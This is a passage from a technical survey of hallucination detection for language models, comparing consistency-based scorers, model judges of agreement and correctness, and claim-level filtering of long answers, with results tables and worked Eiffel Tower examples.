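| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 0.582 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 0.611 |
| Word counts | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 0.647 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 0.741 |
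| Prompted judge | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 0.783 |

The question-answering method generates multiple-choice questions about the original passage and checks whether a second model chooses the same answers when given the samples. The word-count method finds the word in each sentence that is rarest across the samples. It needs no neural network, yet it beat BERTScore on every measure except the harder task.

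On false sentences, the judge beat NLI by less than one point, but the baseline of 72.96 left the better methods little room to differ. On the harder task, the judge beat NLI by eight points, and NLI did slightly worse than BERTScore.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the real opening paragraph from Wikipedia. On the harder task, this raised the judge's AUC-PR from 53.19 to 65.26, while NLI gained only three points and BERTScore lost five despite the better evidence. Some of the judge's mistakes on that task therefore came from errors in the samples.

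### Which model should judge

GPT-3 could check its own passages, but ChatGPT was a slightly better judge. With four samples per passage, the correlation with human labels was 0.731 for GPT-3 and 0.765 for ChatGPT. Despite these similar correlations, the two judges gave different verdicts on 1,405 of 7,632 pairs (18%), a kappa of about 0.63.

Averaging explains how judges that disagree so often can rank passages about equally well. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the samples really do support a sentence. The judge answers yes to a fraction $t$ of those samples and, by mistake, to a fraction $f$ of the rest. The expected confidence score is then

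$$t\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (t-f)\pi$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, true agreement of 0.8 becomes 0.74 and true agreement of 0.3 becomes 0.34. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order. The order changes only if the error rates differ between questions, for example because some answers are easier to reword than others. Drawing more samples does not correct this error.

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-3 model, text-curie-001, and the original LLaMA were too weak to judge whether two answers agree. Small models have since improved. In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) put the same question to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which scored 92.85 on the false sentences, compared with 94.00 for GPT-4o.

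That result does not extend to every small model. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested a rule on trivia questions under which a model gives its answer only if at least half of its further samples are consistent with it. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers fell from 40.5% of the questions to 1.7%, but its correct answers also fell, from 55.5% to 14.8%. The smaller Gemma-2-2B kept most of its correct answers, which fell from 58.5% to 50.0%. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to check consistency reliably, and suggested using a more capable model as the judge. Some correct answers may also have been lost because the samples really did differ, since they were drawn at a temperature of 1.0.

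### Results on other kinds of text

For two years, the GPT-3 biographies were almost the only dataset for testing these methods on long texts. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) added a second, FavaMultiSamples. It has 460 passages that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote in response to varied requests for information, with 20 samples per passage and human labels for 5,660 sentences. Only 21.7% of the sentences contain a hallucination, so the random baseline is much lower than for the biographies.

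On the new dataset, a Llama-3.1-70B judge had an AUC-PR of 46.91 for false sentences, and NLI had 32.58. The same judge had scored 93.60 on the biographies, where NLI was only about one point behind. The biography results therefore understated the judge's advantage, at least for text like that in the new dataset. Even so, with a score of 46.91, an operator who wanted to catch most of the false sentences would have to review many true ones. The GPT-3.5 version that wrote some of the passages was no longer available, so a later version wrote the samples, and some of the disagreement may reflect the change of model rather than a lack of knowledge.

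Sawczyn and colleagues built the dataset to test FactSelfCheck, which uses a language model to break each sentence into three-part facts, such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure". In one version, the judge checks whether each sampled passage supports each fact. Another version also extracts facts from the samples and counts how many samples contain an identical fact. Both versions score whole sentences best when they use the score of the sentence's most doubtful fact.

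Splitting the sentences did not clearly improve detection. The version that checks facts against the sampled text scored slightly below SelfCheckGPT at detecting false sentences in the biographies (92.45 against 93.60), and it also scored below SelfCheckGPT on FavaMultiSamples, with 42.80. The counting version scored 48.52 on FavaMultiSamples, slightly above SelfCheckGPT, but its score for identifying true sentences was 80.21, barely above the 78.30 expected from guessing.

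FactSelfCheck has the advantage of locating the error. When GPT-4o tried to correct the biographies without help, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because GPT-4o also assessed the corrections, using the real Wikipedia text, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for "suspect" on the same data.

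Muhammed and colleagues tested judges on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and the researchers labelled one and used it as the original response. About 86% of the labelled solutions were wrong. The table gives AUC-PR multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 86.3 | 13.7 |
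| NLI | 87.64 | 17.45 |
| GPT-3.5, direct verdict | 95.66 | 56.95 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning in steps | 95.28 | 57.62 |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 93.93 | 24.26 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in steps | 94.89 | 30.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct verdict | 94.79 | 37.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning in steps | 91.77 | 24.89 |

The NLI classifier did little better than guessing, which is unsurprising because it was trained on ordinary English sentences. Every judge did better, but the high baseline makes the figures in the first column look more impressive than they are. The second column is more informative, although it depends on only 137 correct solutions. GPT-3.5 did far better in that column than the newer GPT-4o, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of agreement.

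Part of the difficulty may be the question itself, because it is unclear whether one solution "supports" another that reaches the same answer by a different route. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so comparing final answers by exact match would avoid this ambiguity and need no judge.

### Telling the judge what to compare

Newer prompts define agreement more precisely. Altinisik and colleagues give the judge the question, a reference response and a candidate response, and ask whether both responses name the same "answer entity", such as the person or place that the question asks for. The judge must ignore correctness, tone, explanations and side details. It replies "consistent", "inconsistent" or "not attempted".

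Using a language model as the judge solves some problems that NLI classifiers have. The judge counts a short name and a long sentence containing it as consistent, whatever else the sentence adds. It gives refusals their own label, so two different ways of saying "I don't know" don't look like conflicting answers.

However, the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore numbers and dates. This is sensible for a question like who designed the Eiffel Tower, because a wrong date elsewhere in the response does not change the name. But if the question is when the tower opened, ignoring dates conflicts with comparing the answers, and the judge could reasonably label "1889" and "1887" consistent. An operator with questions about quantities or dates should remove that instruction.

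Altinisik and colleagues use a different prompt to prepare training data, and it does count dates as something two responses can conflict on. They also show the judge the correct answer and have it assess correctness before consistency. They instruct the judge to keep the two assessments separate, but putting both in one prompt makes them easier to confuse.

### Comparing programs

Agreement is harder to define for computer code. Two programs can look very different and do the same thing, while changing "<" to "<=" can break a program without altering anything else. For code, Chauhan and colleagues replace the NLI classifier with a language model that decides whether two programs would produce identical outputs for all valid inputs. The functional equivalence rate is the share of samples that the judge considers equivalent to the original:

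$$\mathrm{FER}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y \equiv \tilde{y}_j]$$

Functional entropy uses the same verdicts to group the programs, then measures how spread out the programs are across the groups, as semantic entropy does for ordinary answers.

*Functional Entropy* (2026), by the developers of uqlm, tested these scorers on more than 1,700 problems in three programming languages, using five language models. Judge-based scorers had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark and consistently did better than the same scorers with an NLI classifier. This is some of the best evidence for agreement judges, because a program's correctness can be tested by running it, as Chauhan and colleagues did in their own code experiments.

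The judge's verdict on two programs is still an estimate. No general method can decide whether any two programs always behave alike, and a judge reading the code could miss a difference that appears only for an empty list or a very large number. Repeated errors also remain a problem. If otherwise equivalent programs all mishandle the empty list in the same way, even a perfect judge would rate them fully consistent.

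### When the judge relies on what it knows

A language model judging agreement should use only the texts it is given, but information stored from its training can influence its verdict. Suppose the original response and all the samples give 1887 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The correct verdict on agreement is yes for every sample, but the model might answer no because the date is wrong.

Here the mistake would help by lowering the score of a false answer. But the judge may have learned something false. For example, the original response and the samples might all say, correctly, that Claudette Colvin refused to give up her bus seat before Rosa Parks did. A judge that has learned the popular story, in which Parks came first, might answer no and lower the score of a true answer. If the same model writes and judges the answers, any falsehood it has learned is likely to affect both tasks.

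Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models on text with the names of people, places and other entities replaced, so that the models learned fewer facts about those entities. When working from imperfect retrieved evidence, these models did up to 20–25% better, in relative terms, than standard models. This suggests that stored facts can interfere with a model's use of the text in its prompt, but the size of the effect may differ when the model only has to compare two answers.

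The judge's own knowledge could also distort test results. The GPT-3 biographies are about people with long Wikipedia entries, so ChatGPT may have recognised some false sentences without help from the samples. If it did, it would do less well on subjects it knows nothing about, such as a company's internal records. One way to check is to replace the names in both texts with invented ones and see whether the verdicts change.

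A direct instruction may make the judge less likely to solve the question itself. *CorpusQA* (2026) uses a language model to grade answers against a reference, and its prompt tells the model to decide whether two answers are equivalent "without attempting to solve the original problem". The same prompt would suit an agreement judge. Leaving the question out would also give the judge less opportunity to solve it, but answers such as "1889" and "1887" are hard to interpret without a question.

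### Verdicts that change

A reliable judge should give the same verdict on the same pair of answers each time, even if the answers are swapped or the prompt is worded slightly differently. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, as Sawczyn and colleagues did, removes most of the random variation between runs but not the effects of order and wording.

Researchers have developed checks for these effects mainly in preference judges, which choose the better of two responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a preference changes when the two responses swap places, and how many preferences in a set would have to change to form a logically consistent ranking. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests both orders with three versions of the instructions, including one that is stricter about errors and one that requires the judge to check the evidence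 first. Each of its five judges therefore assesses every item six times.

Both checks can be adapted for agreement judges. If a prompt asks whether two answers are equivalent, swapping them should not change the verdict. This does not apply to SelfCheckGPT's question, because "31 March 1889" supports "1889" but not the reverse. If a judge finds that answer A matches B and B matches C, it should also find that A matches C. When it doesn't, scorers that group answers by comparing each one with a group's first member produce groups that depend on which answer came first.

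The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. Sawczyn and colleagues tried a longer SelfCheckGPT prompt with examples and explicit permission to reason, and AUC-PR on the biographies fell only slightly, from 93.60 to 93.38. The overall ranking was stable, but many individual verdicts could have changed and cancelled out. On the AIME problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama 3.1's score for correct solutions by 13 points and raised GPT-4o's by 6. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore work badly with another.

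Using the model as a classifier instead of asking it a question can change its score even more. Muhammed and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on MNLI as NLI classifiers. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 92.87 on the false sentences in the biographies, about the same as DeBERTa. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.85 when asked the yes-or-no question, but only 76.85 after the same kind of training.

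### Where to draw the line

Two judges can each be stable but disagree because they have different standards. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to decide whether outputs from a dialogue task had equivalent content. Their kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.63 for GPT-3 and ChatGPT on the biographies. The two figures come from different tasks, and the dialogue outputs were a selected set that probably contained many borderline cases.

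Judges agree much more closely on short factual answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters as graders and found an average difference of 1.4% in their accuracy. Where they differed, the smaller model was usually stricter and tended to reject correct answers with unexpected wording. The paper's data include the pair "Poland" and "the early Polish state", which mean the same thing in context but share no words. In a consistency scorer, a judge this strict would lower the confidence of true answers that can be phrased in many ways. Averaging does not remove this error because it affects some answers more than others.

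Some of these disagreements can't be resolved until someone defines the task. A historian may need the exact day the tower opened, while a quiz needs only the year. An operator can settle such cases by stating in the prompt how precise a date must be and whether a vaguer answer counts as agreement. The operator can then check whether the judge follows the rule by testing it on a few dozen hand-labelled pairs, including borderline ones.

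### Cost compared with an NLI classifier

Checking all 1,908 sentences against 20 samples took 38,160 calls to the judge. Manakul and colleagues estimated that this cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at 2023 prices. They concluded that NLI might be the most practical choice, since it came close to the judge's results with much less computation.

The number of calls grows quickly with the length of the text. SelfCheckGPT needs about 160 calls for an average biography of eight sentences, and the version of FactSelfCheck that checks each fact against the sampled text needs about 470. For a short answer with five samples, judging takes only five calls, each with a brief prompt and a one-word reply, and generating the samples may well take more compute than judging them. With ten samples, Chauhan and colleagues' functional equivalence rate takes 10 comparisons, while functional entropy,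 which groups the answers, can take up to 55.

Small open models have narrowed the price gap between judges and classifiers since 2023. An operator can run an 8-billion-parameter judge on a single graphics processor, though it is still many times larger than a DeBERTa classifier. The classifier is usually good enough for short factual sentences in English, where a judge adds little for its extra cost. The judge is easier to justify for code and for long or varied answers, where the measured gains are much larger. An operator could also run the classifier on every pair and call the judge only when the classifier's most likely label is the ambiguous "neutral".

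## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or report usually mixes true and false statements, and readers can't tell from one confidence score for the whole text which statements to check. Comparing whole texts also becomes less informative as they get longer. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked six models for biographies. These averaged more than 200 words, compared with about two for a TriviaQA answer. Methods designed for short answers tended to rate all these long texts as similar, whether or not their details agreed.

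Long samples also differ in what they mention. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues considered but rejected regenerating each sentence of a biography and comparing the versions, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Such differences reflect only the model's uncertainty about which fact to give next.

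### Three stages

Bouchard and colleagues, who compared scorers for long answers in 2026, divide scoring into three stages. The scorer splits the original response into units, gives each unit a confidence score, and combines these into one score for the whole response. The units are either sentences, which ordinary software can separate, or claims, which a language model has to extract. A claim is a short statement of a single fact that makes sense on its own. In their tests, a biography of about 90 words had about 5 sentences and 23 claims.

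Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors, but apparently few. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims extracted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One misstated the original text, 13 needed more context to make sense, and 3 further claims were missing. Claims can also overlap, so an average over them can count the same fact more than once. One example in the extraction prompt turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

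Besides writing the answers and extracting the claims, a language model may merge lists of claims, turn claims into questions, answer those questions, judge whether a sample supports a claim, or rewrite the text after filtering. Different models can do these jobs. In the 2026 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted and merged the claims and wrote the questions for every model tested, and a DeBERTa classifier judged support.

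### Comparing each unit with whole samples

The simplest family of scorers compares a unit $s$ with each complete sampled response $\tilde{y}_j$:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a(\tilde{y}_j,s)$$

Here $a$ is usually the probability that the sample entails the unit, or one minus the probability that it contradicts it. Suppose the original response is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. It is a wrought-iron tower in Paris." Three samples come back:

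1. "The Eiffel Tower, in Paris, opened in 1889."
2. "The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron tower in Paris. It opened in 1889."
3. "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1887."

With a perfect classifier, the three claims in the original would score as follows.

| Claim | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1887 | Contradicts | Contradicts | Supports | 0.33 | 0.33 |
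| It is in Paris | Supports | Supports | Supports | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| It is made of wrought iron | No mention | Supports | No mention | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Entailment gives the false date and the true but rarely mentioned material the same score, while non-contradiction separates them. Entailment would do better on an invented award that no sample mentioned, scoring it 0 where non-contradiction would score it 1.

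LUQ, by Zhang and colleagues, belongs to this family and uses sentences as its units. Like SelfCheckGPT's NLI version, it leaves out the neutral label. It measures entailment instead of contradiction, but this only reverses the scale, because the two probabilities add up to one without the neutral label. LUQ differs more substantially from SelfCheckGPT in treating each response in turn as the original and averaging the results, so it scores the question instead of one answer.

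On biographies, LUQ's uncertainty scores correlated with factuality at between −0.60 (GPT-4) and −0.85 (Gemini 1.0 Pro). The correlation was stronger than SelfCheckGPT's for all six models, by 0.01 to 0.07. LUQ-Atomic, which scores claims instead of sentences, strengthened it by a further 0.02 to 0.06. GPT-4 had the weakest correlation and also declined to write about roughly 30% of the most obscure people, which removed many of the cases that are easiest to flag.

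### Comparing each unit with its best match

NLI classifiers work better on short texts, so a second family splits the samples too and looks for the closest unit in each:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{s'\in\tilde{y}_j}a(s',s)$$

SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore version does this with sentences, and so does LUQ-Pair, which uses NLI. LUQ-Pair did slightly better than LUQ for every model that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it needs many more comparisons.

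Taking the maximum works poorly if $a$ is non-contradiction. In sample 2 above, the second sentence contradicts "It opened in 1887", but the first, about wrought iron, does not, so the maximum is 1 and the contradiction doesn't lower the score. Almost any sample of several sentences will contain one that doesn't contradict a given claim. This probably explains why matched non-contradiction had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.50 on Bouchard and colleagues' science and geography questions, no better than guessing.

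### Turning each unit into a question

A third approach asks about each claim directly, which avoids the problem of samples that mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, had a language model write questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. For each question, they computed semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

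Bouchard and colleagues generalise the method so that it works with other comparison functions. If $r_0,\dots,r_m$ are the model's answers to the question written for $s$, then

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a(r_0,r_j)$$

This version compares the new answers only with one another and leaves out the original claim. If the original response gives 1887 as the year the tower opened, but the model answers "1889" every time it is asked, the false claim scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues' version would detect the disagreement because it includes the claim in the comparison.

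Small claims are also hard to turn into good questions. Asking about Katherine Ryan's profession is a poor way to check the true claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", because any of her five professions is a correct answer. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question suggests it, so agreement between the replies reveals little. A sentence listing all five professions avoids the problem. Farquhar and colleagues' larger units could contain several such facts, which may be another reason for their better results.

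### Building a graph

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, proposed the fourth family. They extract claims from several responses, merge duplicates, and draw a graph with one node for each claim and one for each response. A line joins a claim to a response that entails it. Counting a claim's lines gives its degree centrality, which amounts to the entailment score from the first family. Closeness centrality also takes account of the rest of the graph. For a graph with $R$ responses and $C$ claims, where $d(s,v)$ is the number of steps from claim $s$ to node $v$, it is

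$$c(s)=\frac{R+2(C-1)}{\sum_{v\neq s}d(s,v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, which a claim reaches if every response supports it. The Eiffel Tower graph has four responses, including the original, and four claims, because the samples add "It opened in 1889". "It is in Paris" scores 10/10, or 1. "It is made of wrought iron" scores 10/14, or 0.71, and "It opened in 1887" scores 10/16, or 0.63. Two responses support each of the last two claims, but wrought iron scores higher because it appears in a response with each date, while the two dates never appear together. The scores don't show which date is right, since "It opened in 1889" also scores 0.63.

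With five responses per subject, Jiang and colleagues found that scoring claims by closeness instead of counting supporting responses raised AUROC on biographies from 0.835 to 0.892 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.812 to 0.843 for GPT-4. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, because a count out of five has few possible values. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count also raised GPT-3.5's AUROC, to 0.870.

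### The 2026 comparison

Bouchard and colleagues tested all four families on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote an original response and ten samples for each of 500 biographies from FActScore, a benchmark that checks claims against Wikipedia, and each of 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every unit against the relevant Wikipedia article, so its grading errors affect all the results. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models for the best scorer in each family, unless a scorer is named.

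| Scorer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples, entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claim against whole samples, non-contradiction | 0.63–0.73 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Graph of claims and responses | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim turned into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentence against whole samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentence against best match | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
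| Sentence turned into questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Comparing claims with whole samples by entailment scored best, or within 0.01 of the best, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph's advantage had almost disappeared. One likely reason is that this study averaged the classifier's entailment probabilities, which rarely tie, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts. The two studies also used different models and questions.

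Entailment beat non-contradiction in all ten settings, although non-contradiction did better in the Eiffel Tower example. The ten results suggest that false claims in long answers are more often missing from the other samples than contradicted by them.

Sentences were harder to score than claims. A sentence counts as correct only if the article supports everything in it, and 35% to 58% of sentences passed this test, compared with 65% to 79% of claims. A sample that supports four facts in a sentence but omits the fifth does not entail the sentence, so it gets the same score as a sample that supports none of them.

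### Why the ranking changed for whole responses

Bouchard and colleagues scored each whole response by averaging its claim scores, then measured how these averages correlated with the share of correct claims. They also tried the short-answer scorers on whole responses. The table gives the range of correlations across the five models.

| Response score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
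| Average claim entailment | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Average closeness centrality | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Average claim non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Average non-contradiction of answers to claim questions | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| BERTScore of whole responses | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| NCP of whole responses | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |

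BERTScore did better than non-contradiction probability (NCP) on biographies for every model. It was almost useless on the other set, where NCP had the highest correlation of any scorer for GPT-4o mini.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging noisier claim scores may partly explain the change, but this can't account for the change in whole-response scorers, which use no claim scores. The choice of subjects explains the change more fully. FActScore's biographies range from famous people to very obscure ones. A model may invent different details about an obscure person in each sample, so low similarity is a good sign of false content. The science and geography subjects were the 100 with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category. There are many true facts to choose from on these subjects, and the prompt called for only some. Samples could therefore differ because they contain different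 facts, which lowers BERTScore and entailment but not non-contradiction.

This would also explain why the question-based scorer did well here despite being poor at judging single claims. Its average measures how consistently the model answers questions about a subject, which may reflect the model's general knowledge of that subject better than the accuracy of any particular claim. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it does suggest that an operator should choose a response-level scorer by comparing scorers on questions like those users will ask, with a similar mix of obscure and familiar subjects.

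Averaging the claim scores worked better than most alternatives. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, because one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the other twenty. The lowest score may still suit high-risk uses where a single unsupported claim is unacceptable.

### Calibration and thresholds

Claim scores rank claims better than they estimate probabilities. Entailment had an expected calibration error of 0.10 to 0.17 across the ten settings, so a score of 0.8 could correspond to 65% or 95% correct. PageRank, a graph measure based on a random walk, had errors above 0.6 even though it ranked claims fairly well. PageRank values add up to one across all the nodes, and a typical graph had about 75 claims, so the average score was close to 0.01. Read as a probability, that would mean about 1% of the claims were correct, when about 70% were.

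Bouchard and colleagues also chose a threshold on one dataset and applied it to the other. For Llama 4's claims, F1 fell by at most 0.028, and they conclude that thresholds transfer well if the scorer stays the same. The test was probably too easy. Keeping every claim would give an F1 of about 0.85 on the science and geography set, and the thresholds tuned on that set reached only 0.84, so they must have rejected few claims. A threshold meant to remove most errors might transfer less well. Moving a threshold to a different scorer sometimes failed, and in one case cut F1 from 0.60 to 0.31 for sentences in biographies.

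### What each family costs

These figures come from applying Bouchard and colleagues' formulas to a response with 25 claims in 5 sentences. The question-based scorers are assumed to use five extra answers per question, with one question per claim and two per sentence. The other scorers are assumed to use ten samples.

| Scorer | Comparisons | Extra language-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence against whole samples | 50 | 10 |
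| Sentence against best match | 250 | 10 |
| Sentence turned into questions | 50 | 65 |
| Claim against whole samples | 250 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and responses | 750 | 31 |
| Claim turned into a question | 125 | 176 |

Comparing each claim with every claim in the samples would take about 6,250 comparisons, which the researchers considered too many to run. On one modest GPU, the comparisons for a whole dataset took about 2.5 hours when claims were compared with whole samples and 7.5 hours for the graph. Since the graph was at best slightly more accurate, comparing claims with about five whole samples is the better default.

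### When the samples agree on an invented story

Claims in a long answer depend on one another. A model that gets someone's profession wrong tends to add a matching career, employers and prizes. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, show a case where several samples contained much the same false biography, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked separately about the person's profession. Comparing claims with other samples misses this kind of error.

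Their method combines claim entailment with questions asked outside the original text. The model answers up to three questions about each claim, then estimates how far the answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. A contradiction also lowers confidence in later claims, with less effect on those further away. Unlike the question-based scorers in the 2026 comparison, this method checks the new answers against the original claims. Compared with entailment alone, it raised average AUROC over six models from 0.833 to 0.864 on 50 biographies, and from 0.723 to 0.740 on 50 more varied topics.

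The gain is modest for the work involved. Scoring GPT-4o's 235 biographical responses required more than 31,000 short answers, and the method used about 47% more tokens than the graph approach. It also can't detect a wrong profession if the model gives the same one when asked directly.

### Removing doubtful claims

With claim scores, a system can edit an answer instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. Jiang and colleagues describe uncertainty-aware decoding, in which the system drops claims that score below a threshold and a language model writes the rest into a new text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims in the biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

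By those figures, 72 of every 100 original claims were true and 28 were false. The filter removed about 27 true claims and 23 false ones, leaving 45 true and 5 false, so slightly more than half of the claims it removed were true. With entailment scores, the true claims it removes will tend to be those that few samples mention, such as the tower's wrought iron, and these may be the details a reader most wanted.

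Jiang and colleagues recover some of this material by also keeping well-supported claims from the samples. In their test with GPT-3.5, closeness scores produced 70% more true claims than the best alternative when 95% of the claims had to be correct. Adding claims from the samples increased the number of true claims but lowered the highest accuracy that filtering could reach.

A strict filter can delete every claim in an answer. Jiang and colleagues give an empty answer a perfect factuality score and an informativeness score of zero, so they report both. The same problem affects systems that write answers from retrieved documents and use conformal filtering, which sets the threshold from labelled examples to meet a chosen reliability target. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a system can score high on factuality while leaving many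 answers empty. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), the strictest setting raised the share of GPT-6 Luna's non-empty answers that were fully supported from 65% to 89% on one question set, but left only 17% of questions with an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that such filters also become unreliable when the questions differ from those used to set the threshold.

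Filtering can also mislead readers, because the edited text looks more certain and no longer shows where the doubts were. The uqlm package therefore returns the original response and every claim's score along with the edited version. An interface could use these to highlight doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

Another option is to make a doubtful claim less specific. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write vaguer versions of each low-confidence claim and keep the most specific one that passes the threshold. "It opened on 31 March 1889" might become "It opened in 1889" or "It opened in the late nineteenth century", and the system deletes the claim only if every version fails. Across five models and two benchmarks, this balanced errors against retained information better than deleting claims did, by up to 36% on their summary measure.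 Their main tests used the model's stated confidence, but the procedure can also use consistency scores. Entailment would work well here, because samples that disagree about the day can still all support the year.

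## Language models as judges of whether an answer is correct

Scorers that compare a model's answers with one another cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. A language model judging correctness might detect it, because it assesses the answer itself. But without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which may contain the same errors or gaps.

### Prompts and scales

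Bouchard and Chauhan give the judge a prompt that allows three replies, scored 1, 0 and 0.5. They repeat the instructions in capital letters to keep the judge to the format, and they forbid it to answer the question again. A self-judge is the model that wrote the answer, and it receives the prompt as a new request, without the earlier conversation. An external judge is a different model, and a panel combines the verdicts of several models.

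With only three possible scores, many answers tie. Suppose a judge is never unsure, and approves a share $a$ of the correct answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Counting each tie as half a win gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

A judge can have high accuracy and still approve most wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves 95% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones is right 88% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.60.

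Two other methods give a finer scale. In the first, an operator asks the judge to state its confidence as a number, usually from 0 to 100. In the second, P(True), which dates from 2022, the operator asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. P(True) breaks most ties, but it is a white-box method because it needs token probabilities.

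### What a judge can add to consistency

Chen and Mueller combine consistency scoring with self-judging because a model may give the same nonsensical answer in every sample and still recognise the flaw when asked to check it. A self-judge helps only if checking an answer draws on different information from producing one, or is easier. If the judge just answers the question again and compares the results, it amounts to one more sample and will approve any error the model always makes. Substituting a number into an equation is easier than solving the equation, but it is less clear that "Did the Eiffel Tower open in 1887?" is easier to answer than "When did the Eiffel Tower open?"

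Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better than semantic entropy on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, but in the worst case it was little better than guessing.

### BSDetector's self-reflection

Chen and Mueller's BSDetector asks the model two follow-up questions about its original answer. The first asks whether the answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain. The second asks, "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?" and offers the same choices. Both require an explanation before the verdict. The average of the two results, scored on the same three-point scale, is the self-reflection certainty, $S$. With $O$ for observed consistency, the final score is

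$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

Chen and Mueller used these weights in all their experiments. An operator who trusts the model's self-assessment should lower the 0.7, although Chen and Mueller recommend raising it.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the true answer "1889" had an observed consistency of 0.66. If the model answers "Correct" to both follow-up questions, the final score is 0.76. The false answer "1887", repeated in every sample, has an observed consistency of about 1 and scores 0.70 if the model answers "Incorrect" both times. Self-reflection then ranks the true answer higher, but one "I am not sure" about that answer would lower its score to 0.69 and reverse the ranking. Self-reflection cannot bring a fully consistent answer below 0.70, so a threshold at or below that level will not flag an error repeated in every sample.

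The table gives AUROC for BSDetector and for simpler methods. "Plain sampling" uses an NLI model to compare the samples but leaves out the step-by-step prompt, exact matching and self-reflection. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide token probabilities.

| Question set | Model | BSDetector | Self-reflection alone | Plain sampling | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.867 | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
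| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.660 | – |
| SVAMP | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.936 | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| SVAMP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.671 | – |
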